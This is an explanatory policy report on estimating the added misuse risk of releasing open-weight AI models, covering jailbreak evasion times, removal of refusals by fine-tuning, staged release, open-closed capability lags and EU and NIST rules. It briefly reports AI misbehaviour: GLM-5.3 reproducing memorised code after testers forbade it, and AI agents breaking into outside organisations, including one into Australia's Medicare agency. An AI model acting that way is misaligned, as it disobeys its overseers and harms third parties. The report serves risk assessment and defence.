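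Closed models also differ too much to form a single baseline. FAR.AI's testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and none in Claude Fable 5, so for harms where Grok 4.5 is capable enough, much of the risk may already exist. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tested 12 models as agents, found no consistent difference between open and closed models. The closed models Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash were among those with the highest attack success rates, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 did better than every model outside the Claude series. But GLM-5.1's good result holds only until someone removes its safeguards. An assessor should therefore set the closed baseline's evasion time to that of the most accessible closed model that is capable enough for the harm.

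### The argument that equivalent models are already available

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, holds that a release adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. OpenAI relied on a similar comparison with other open-weight models when it released gpt-oss. The full argument has five premises:

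1. An available model is as capable as the new one for the harm in question.
2. The two remain equal after attackers have tampered with them.
3. The existing model costs attackers no more to run.
4. Attackers can get it as easily.
5. They will still be able to get it later.

Attackers gain nothing from the release if all five are true, but if any is false, the release may add risk even though the two models score similarly on a benchmark.

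Claims of equal capability depend heavily on the test. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* reports that GLM-5.2 found 39% of one type of access-control flaw in a test by the security company Semgrep, compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's general coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test it had written itself so that no model could have seen the answers.

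GLM-5.3's ranking also varied by test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai's own tests put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but behind both at building exploits. It completed three of 13 scenarios in Irregular's multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate, somewhat different assessment. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in a test of finding planted flaws. Two models that have both memorized the code could score equally on such a test but differ in how well they find flaws in a company's private software.

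Tampering can also change the comparison. Kumari reports that when Anthropic weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, the copy kept most of its normal abilities, but another model might lose more. An assessor should remove the refusals from both models, or give both the same malicious training, before comparing them. Comparing a new model without refusals to the released version of an old one exaggerates the added risk, while comparing two released versions can hide it, for instance if only the older model had dangerous material filtered out of its training data.

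Open-weight models can cost more or less to run than closed ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives average costs per task on a general benchmark of $0.68 for GLM-5.3, $0.44 for GLM-5.2, $0.84 for the open-weight Kimi K3 and $2.34 for the closed Claude Opus 5. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that a US model did about as well as the best DeepSeek model for 35% less. Attackers care about the cost per success. With invented figures, a model that costs $1 a try and succeeds once in ten tries costs $10 per success, while one that costs $2 a try and succeeds half the time costs $4.

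Hosts' prices also leave out the cost of running a model privately, which an attacker may prefer to do because nobody else sees the requests. Hindustan Times gives GLM-5.2's size as 744 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes, more than twice what eight H100 chips can hold. A smaller model with the same abilities would therefore add risk, because more people could run it privately. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, built an exploit from two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and it cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, so cost is hardly an obstacle to work of that kind.

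Two open-weight models on the same download site are about equally easy to get, though a popular one is more likely to have instructions and copies with the safeguards removed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the marketplace OpenRouter showing that open models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025. Closed models are harder to get where developers ban accounts or vet customers. Axios reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, so at that stage another developer could not fairly have cited the model as available to criminals.

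The last premise is often the weakest when the existing model is closed, because its developer can fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model. Suppose an open-weight release adds nothing in January because everyone can jailbreak an equally capable closed model. If the closed model's developer fixes the jailbreak in July and restores 30 weeks of evasion time, the open-weight model then adds harm at a rate of 52.6 units a year. An existing open-weight model lasts longer as a baseline, although the advantage it gives attackers may shrink as defenders learn to stop the attacks it helps with.

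A developer that assigns a new model less added risk because an equivalent is already available should apply the same reasoning to the benefits. If attackers gain little for that reason, defenders and researchers probably gain little too, unless the new model is cheaper or easier to adapt. Those advantages could also help attackers. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't sufficient for release decisions because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. The framework also covers only known risks.

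### How small increases accumulate

Even a correct estimate of marginal risk can mislead if every developer looks only at its own release. Suppose that yearly risk starts at 100 units and each of five releases raises it by 8% compared with the world just before that release:

100 × 1.08⁵ = 146.9

Total risk has risen by about 47%. Under a rule that no release may add more than 10%, all five releases pass. The next five would also pass, and by then the risk would have more than doubled.

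The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the same warning, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). The problem is made worse by imprecise measurement. Expert estimates of risk can differ several-fold, so no assessor could reliably detect an increase of 8%. A developer that reports each undetectable increase as zero would report a total of zero after five releases.

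The increases don't always compound. If five equivalent models each add 8% to the same starting risk, the total may rise by just 8%, because attackers need only one of them. Better defences can also offset part of the growth. If they cut the risk by 5% after each release, the total rises by about 14% over five releases instead of 47%. An assessor therefore needs a recent baseline to measure what the latest release adds and a fixed one to measure how much the total risk has changed.

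A baseline that rises with the best closed models can also reduce the testing recommended for a model whose abilities have not changed. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends the most intensive tests for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. As closed models improve, a model can move from the middle group to the lightest one, even though it would help a criminal just as much as before. The framework partly guards against this by recommending that developers suspend or postpone any release that crosses a red line, meaning an unacceptable outcome such as a serious biological or cyber threat.

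### If other developers release anyway

A developer may reply that holding back would change little because someone else would publish an equivalent model. Axios reported in August that some US companies were slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies pressed ahead. If h is the chance that another developer publishes an equivalent at about the same time, the release's expected added harm falls to

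(1 − h) × M

In the invented example, M is 52.6 units when the baseline is a safeguarded closed model. If h is 80%, the expected addition is 10.5 units.

The reply is reasonable if the developer has evidence for h. The evidence should be specific to the capability and date, since few companies can train a leading model. Developers also influence one another, so h may depend on what the first developer does. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, which suggests that even a company committed to open weights can accept some delay. If an equivalent model arrives a few months later, defenders can use those months to fix flaws, as they did with Mythos Preview.

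The reply also fails as a way of dividing responsibility. Suppose two developers hold equally capable open-weight models and each is certain the other will publish. Each calculates an added risk of zero, both publish, and the yearly harm rises by 52.6 units. One way to count this harm is to average each developer's added risk over the two possible orders of release, which assigns 26.3 units to each. A government that can influence both developers should consider the full 52.6 units.

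Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework can show where developers and others need to coordinate but can't make them do so. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai proposes that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. It also recommends new tests whenever the training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. A single developer can carry out these reviews and tests for its own models but usually knows little about what others plan to publish. Public bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which already compare open-weight models with closed ones, are better placed to review the cumulative trend across developers.

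Such a review could keep a fixed starting date, estimate the total risk from all existing models and defences, and allow the next release to add only as much risk as remains under a set limit. If the limit in the invented series were 130 units, the first three releases would bring the total to 126.0, leaving 4.0. The fourth would add 10.1, so its developer would have to reduce the risk or wait for better defences, even though the release would raise the total by only 8%.

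## Risk over time when a model can be withdrawn and when it cannot

A limit on total risk is easier to keep if the developer can withdraw a dangerous model, which requires control of the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close one it has published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A risk estimate for a closed model therefore has to hold until the developer can respond to new information, while one for an open-weight model has to hold for as long as attackers find the model useful.

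### What a developer can still change

When someone reports a new jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can retrain the classifiers for every user at once, switch off a risky feature, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to install it get the fix. A company that runs a chatbot might install it. An attacker would keep the old copy, so these updates can reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse.

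For example, Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code in Irregular's tests after the testers had explicitly forbidden it. Z.ai could train a later version to follow such restrictions better, but companies that had built products on GLM-5.3 would keep the fault until they switched.

Attackers can also use later tools and methods on an old copy of an open-weight model. A closed model's developer faces new methods too, but it can test its safeguards against them and respond. In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore call for a different margin of safety (the gap a developer leaves between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit) for open-weight models. They advise developers to set the capability levels that trigger closer evaluation more cautiously than for a closed model.

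### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

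The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that every customer in the world went 19 days without the model. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic added new safeguards, and for the first week many subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on the model.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic shut off access on the same day a government ordered it to. A developer can therefore stop all use of a closed model within a day, much faster than the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a response. The case is weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a model by choice, because Anthropic was acting under an order.

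It is also unclear how much misuse the suspension prevented. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, 19 days without the model probably made little difference to attackers. In the invented evasion-time example, the closed model adds 11.7 units of harm a year, so a 19-day suspension would prevent at most 0.6 units. If the safeguards had failed completely, it would prevent at most 3.3 units. Even then, repairing the safeguards before the model returned would provide most of the benefit, preventing 52.6 units a year.

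The withdrawal also cut off every legitimate user, including people who defend computer systems. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini cite export controls and blocked requests in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* as reasons for testing open-weight models in their own security product. A withdrawal can therefore push some users towards models that nobody can withdraw. With better controls, fewer legitimate users would lose access. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept the service running for US citizens.

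If Fable 5 had been open-weight, a similar order could have removed it from download sites and commercial hosts, but people who already had the weights could have kept using them.

### How much harm an open release adds

The invented example can now show what permanence means for the estimate. A novice needs 40 weeks with a model that doesn't refuse. If finding and installing a stripped copy takes another week, success takes 41 weeks, and the yearly harm is

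500 × e^(−41/20) = 64.4

units. Without AI it would be 3.4, so the open release adds 61.0 units a year, compared with 11.7 for the closed model. Over three years the open release adds 183 units and the closed model 35.

The three-year figure of 183 units for the open release is based on the assumption that neither attackers' tools nor society's defences improve. If better tools save attackers another five weeks in the second year and five more in the third, the added harm rises from 61.0 units in the first year to 79.3 and then 102.8, for a total of 243. If instead the tools stay the same and better defences reduce the harm by a quarter each year, the total falls to 141. With both changes the total is 178, which is close to 183 only because these invented rates happen to offset each other.

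The same figures give an estimate of the safety margin an open-weight release might need. If the added harm must stay below 13 units a year, and later tools could save attackers ten weeks, the release can add no more than about 6.6 units at the start. The developer of a closed model could start closer to the limit, provided it would notice the change and respond in time.

The three-year total also assumes that no other developer publishes an equivalent. If an equally capable model without working safeguards would have appeared after four months anyway, the open release adds only four months' worth of harm, or 20.3 units. The closed model adds 3.9 over the same period. More generally, the harm added by the open release is

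A = 61.0 × L/12

where L is the lag in months before an equivalent open-weight model would have appeared.

| Assumed lag | Harm added by the open release | Harm added by the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 months | 20.3 | 3.9 |
| 7 months | 35.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 months | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| No equivalent within three years | 183.0 | 35.2 |

The estimate for the open release varies twelvefold across the table, although the model, the attackers and the safeguards are the same in every row. A developer that wants to publish the weights therefore has an incentive to assume a short lag. The open release adds about five times as much harm as the closed one in every row, so the lag doesn't change how the two compare.

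Most of the 20.3 units would also come after the four months had passed, because a novice who started on the day of release would need 41 weeks. The release would make a later rise in harm happen four months sooner. A developer that saw no harm in the first few months could not conclude that the release had been safe.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

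The UK AI Security Institute's July study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed similarly to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test specific skills, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

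AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, and they don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the results to other fields, such as biology.

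| Date published | What the researchers measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
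| December 2026 | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The October 2026 figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the December figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The table doesn't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose by a month while AISI's cyber estimate fell, and the two cyber estimates from 2026 use different tests. An assessor who needs a figure for cyberattacks could reasonably try values from four to seven months. In the invented example, that range gives 20.3 to 35.6 units.

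All these figures are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the same index. A developer that wants to publish a model as strong as Fable 5 needs to know how long other open-weight developers will take to reach that level. The past lag is a good estimate of that time only if the gap stays constant.

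AISI likewise says its four-to-seven-month estimate doesn't predict when, or whether, open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos within six to 12 months. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at building working exploits. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Mythos Preview, and did almost as well on one test of that skill. One test is too little to show that it had caught up in general, but forecasts of a long lag now look risky.

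The leading open-weight developer has a further problem because its own releases help set the measured lag. For Z.ai in August, the relevant question was when someone else would publish a model as capable as GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported in October that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were due in early November. Early benchmark results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into exploits. If so, Z.ai brought the capability forward by roughly two to three months. If the release in the invented example brought the capability forward by two and a half months, it would add 12.7 units.

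Models of equal capability also become easier to run over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. An assessor who expects a large open-weight model to be too expensive for most attackers to run should therefore estimate when a smaller equivalent is likely to appear.

### What defenders can do in the interval

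AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about 14 times the monthly rate of the previous 14 months, when it fixed roughly 420 in total.

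Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to more capable models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. A small organisation with the same model but fewer engineers would probably achieve less. The number of fixes doesn't show how many serious flaws remain. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

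Later experiments by Ament and colleagues exposed a weakness in this strategy. When a project publishes the code for a repair before users receive the update, attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model built working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preparation and early tests, so an attacker would pay about $1,000 per exploit only after someone had done that work. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about the same total spending.

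Both browsers now release updates every week. Suppose repairs become public evenly through the week and users get them at the end of it. An attacker who needs two days to exploit a flaw could then exploit about 71% of the flaws before the update, and one who needs 12 hours could exploit 93%. If the developers published repairs less than 12 hours before each update, neither attacker would be fast enough, although users who installed the update late would still be exposed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

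In biology, suppliers could use the interval to start screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the invented example, if screening halved a novice's chance of success, the open release would add 30.5 units a year instead of 61.0. The benefit would be smaller if some suppliers didn't screen, since attackers would look for them. Getting every supplier to screen could easily take longer than four months, so an assessor should count only the screening likely to be in place when the model comes out.

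Governments can also prepare the organisations that will have to respond. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that security agencies and AI institutes share intelligence, so that tests cover realistic threats and the agencies learn early what new models can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. This advice has to reach hospitals and small companies as well as browser makers, and a lag that gives Mozilla enough time may be much too short for a hospital or a small company.

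### Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a capable model strengthens defenders enough to reduce the overall risk. To test this, let B be the yearly harm in a field without the release, M the harm that misuse of the release would add, and d the share of all this harm that defenders prevent because they have the weights. The release reduces total harm if

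d > M / (B + M)

In the invented example B is 3.4 and M is 61.0, so defenders would have to prevent about 95% of the harm. If the existing harm were 1,000 units, they would need to prevent only 6%, because better defences would also stop attacks unrelated to the new model. The argument is therefore more plausible for common crimes such as hacking than for rare disasters such as engineered epidemics, where better defences have little existing harm to reduce.

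The estimate of d should include only what defenders gain from open weights beyond what closed models already give them. Mozilla's repairs, for instance, came from a closed model that Anthropic shared with selected partners, so they support giving defenders early access but don't show that anyone needed the weights. Open weights help defenders most when they can't get into such programmes or can't send confidential code to another company. They also protect defenders from losing a tool overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

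Open models can also cost defenders less, and defenders can adapt them. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* mentions that the winning team in a US government contest to find and repair software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the job. But lower prices and fine-tuning help attackers as well, and the defender still has to get the repair to users.

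Evidence on the overall balance is thin. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it, but their attacks on Firefox illustrate both effects. GLM-5.3 broke into every version they tried, and they also reported a previously unpublished flaw used in the attacks, which Mozilla then repaired. Lambert (2026) reconsiders the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October". He thinks reports of overstretched emergency teams may mean that the system is working, because more people are repairing flaws. A count of disclosures can't settle the question because it doesn't show who found each flaw first or whether they used an open model.

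For cybersecurity, an assessor could count some benefit to defenders from open weights and report how large that benefit would have to be to offset the misuse, rather than assume without evidence that it is large enough.

### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can gain by learning more about the model first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open release would bring benefits worth 70 units a year and cause either 10 or 112 units of harm a year, with equal probability. The average harm is 61 units, so publishing now has an expected net benefit of 9 units a year, or 27 over three years. If a year of restricted access would reveal the true harm, the developer could wait and publish only in the safer case. It would then have a 50% chance of gaining 60 units a year for the remaining two years, an expected net benefit of 60 units. This calculation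 leaves out the benefits and harms of the year of restricted access.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something that could change its decision. If the year revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, the expected benefit would fall to 18. In this example, the tests must identify the safer case correctly at least 68% of the time to justify the delay. The gain from waiting also shrinks if another developer would publish an equivalent model during the year.

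In August 2026, Z.ai used a short version of staged release for GLM-5.3. It published the model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

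The two weeks gave the partners some time to prepare, but the most detailed public evidence came later. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September. The results from Irregular and from Ament and colleagues appeared in late October. By then the weights had been public for about two months, so no finding could have stopped the release. A longer stage might have let Z.ai use some of this evidence, but it would also have delayed access for defenders outside the group. Z.ai could have shortened the wait by giving several outside testers the model on the first day.

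Thinking Machines, an AI company that has released two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposed a more gradual approach in July. It describes several kinds of access that a developer can grant before publication:

- Trusted defenders use the model through a service and repair the weaknesses they find.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build tools such as misuse detectors.
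- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
- The public uses a monitored version, which lets the developer see what kinds of misuse occur.

The developer widens access only when the evidence supports it, and doesn't automatically publish the weights as the last step. A model too dangerous to publish now might become acceptable once defences improve. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access gives more people a chance to misuse them.

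Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Customers who need to run a model offline, or to be sure that nobody can withdraw it, would still need the weights.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it and a second model internally, had four outside organisations examine Inkling, and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Neither model was at the frontier, so this decision doesn't show how the company would handle a model that gave attackers new capabilities.

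The proposal also leaves open what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, and what should stop the process. A developer could answer these questions before the first stage begins. For example, it might require outside testers to finish a worst-case evaluation, software makers to fix the serious flaws found using the model, and the estimated harm to stay below the limit even if attackers' tools improve. If any of these conditions were not met, the developer would extend the stage. Without such conditions, two weeks of restricted access may do little more than delay a release the developer has already decided on.

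## What rules and company frameworks ask of the assessment

Developers could set most of the conditions discussed so far for themselves. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, and several voluntary texts describe how to do it. These texts differ on whether a developer must estimate residual risk, whether it must test its safeguards under attack, how large a margin of safety it must leave, and what changes when it publishes the weights.

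The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or Z.ai. The Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

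In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its guidelines for comment, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guidelines are voluntary, but the draft gives more practical advice on testing safeguards than the Code does. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI, but that its main work is still testing advanced models. In March 2026, NIST published another document in the same series, on monitoring AI systems after release.

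The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, is also voluntary and covers only open-weight models close to the frontier.

| Question | EU Code | NIST draft | Concordia AI and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers estimate residual risk? | Yes, in numbers or words | Advised | Advised, with wider uncertainty for open weights |
| Must they test safeguards under attack? | Yes, in more depth the more the decision depends on them | Advised, at every level of access an attacker might have | Advised, including attacks that change the weights |
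| What margin of safety must they leave? | An "appropriate" one | Advised, and larger for severe or uncertain risks | A more cautious one for open weights |
| What changes for open weights? | Safeguards must suit the form of release, and the duty to secure the weights ends | Advice to consider offering a service first | Lower capability thresholds and tests of modified copies |

### Estimates of residual risk

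*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's full text. Signatories promise to describe how each systemic risk could arise, model the path to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. They send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, before releasing the model. They must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, in which testers have used fine-tuning, tools and other methods to bring out everything it can do. In the invented evasion-time example, the developer would have to report both 11.7 and 64.3 units of added harm.

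Signatories may give these estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". This is reasonable when the inputs are uncertain, but it can hide important differences. The invented developer added 11.7 units if it was sure to restrict access after its safeguards failed, and 17.0 if it had only a 50% chance of doing so. Both could count as "moderate", although only the first is below the limit of 13. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold, which for the invented developer would include a failure to restrict access.

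The estimate has to cover more than the public service. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, and its definition of use includes use by the developer. A signatory therefore has to consider internal tests like those in which agents broke into other organisations in 2026. If its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory normally has five days after learning of the model's involvement to tell the AI Office. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia's Medicare agency after recording its agent's break-in, although the Code's deadline applies to reports to European authorities, not to victims.

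The Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Signatories define their own tiers, mainly by capability, and justify them to the AI Office. NIST likewise refers to each organisation's own risk tolerance. Two companies could therefore estimate the same risk for the same model and reach opposite decisions while both following the text.

### Tests under attack

The more a release decision depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly signatories of the Code must test them. A developer that relies on classifiers to keep a dangerous model safe has to attack those classifiers thoroughly. One that argues its model lacks the dangerous capability can test its safeguards less, but needs stronger tests of capability. Both have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely they are to weaken later.

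The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions, and evaluator access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Z.ai, which hasn't signed the Code, held back GLM-5.3's weights for half that time, so outsiders who first got access during that delay could not have finished a 20-day evaluation before the weights were published.

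Practice 4.2 of NIST's draft covers testing safeguards with a red team. The team should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer should make up for this, for example by splitting a complex task into parts. The developer should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a public service to the weights, and find the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

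If the team fails when using the service but succeeds when it has the weights, the developer has some evidence for offering the service and none for publishing the model. Practice 5.1 advises developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. Under Practice 5.2, they use that evidence to estimate the residual risk of each planned form of release.

Neither text specifies how many attacks to try or what result counts as a pass. A signatory of the Code might try 1,000 random attacks and report that few succeeded, although FAR.AI's experts had far more success than random attacks did against the same models. The AI Office could object because the Code requires "state-of-the-art" techniques, but what counts as state-of-the-art is debatable.

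### The margin of safety

The real risk can turn out higher than the estimate because of errors in measurement or changes after release. A developer that allows for this releases a model only if

e + b ≤ T

where e is the estimated risk, b the margin of safety and T the highest acceptable risk. Signatories of the Code must allow for three kinds of error: the model may become more capable, testers may have missed something it can already do, and people may get past its safeguards or switch them off. In Practice 5.3, NIST advises developers to consider a margin and to make it larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. Neither text gives a figure.

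In the invented example, the estimated added harm e is 11.7 units and the limit T is 13, which leaves a margin of 1.3 units, or 10% of the limit. But the added harm would reach 13 if evasion took 28.4 weeks instead of the measured 30, so the margin covers an error of only about 5% in the evasion time. The separate test of account bans could easily introduce a larger error. For the harm to stay within the limit even if the true evasion time were 30% below the measured one, the measured time would need to be about 41 weeks. The estimated harm would then be 5.5 units, leaving a margin of 7.5.

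Calculating the margin from possible errors in this way is more informative than choosing a percentage of the limit. But a developer that has already entered a cautious value for evasion time shouldn't also add a margin for it, because that would count the same uncertainty twice.

An open-weight release needs a larger margin, so its acceptable starting figure in the earlier example was 6.6 units instead of 13.

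### What the Code changes for open weights

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risk whether or not they publish the weights. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for the chosen form of release, including against fine-tuning. It also requires testers to be as capable as likely attackers at bringing out a model's capabilities. If those attackers could fine-tune a downloaded copy, the testers would have to do so too, which amounts to a worst-case test. RAND's review found that most developers of open-weight models had met none of its proposed evaluation standards, so developers that signed the Code may have to change their practice.

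The Code no longer requires a developer to protect a model's weights against theft once the developer publishes them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. That reasoning holds only if the downloadable model is at least as useful for every serious harm, which a comparison of general benchmark scores can't establish. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, so some closed models could fall under this exemption within a year of release.

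Signatories can also skip some work on a "similarly safe or safer" model. The comparison is with a reference model that they know well and whose risks they have found acceptable in a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk. It must also introduce no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Signatories then don't need outside evaluators for that risk.

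If benchmark scores were the only test, a developer could release the weights of a model it had previously offered only as a service. The condition on safeguards should prevent this, because the developer's classifiers and account bans no longer apply once the weights are public.

The exemption also limits how far small increases can accumulate. A model exempted from part of the assessment hasn't had a full one, so on the most natural reading it can't serve as the reference for the next model. Each new model would then have to match the fully assessed original. One weakness is that a model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there are other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable.

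If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing assessment. The developer could restrict a closed model in the meantime, but it could not withdraw published weights even if the assessment found them dangerous. Developers of open-weight models would therefore do better to complete the full assessment before release.

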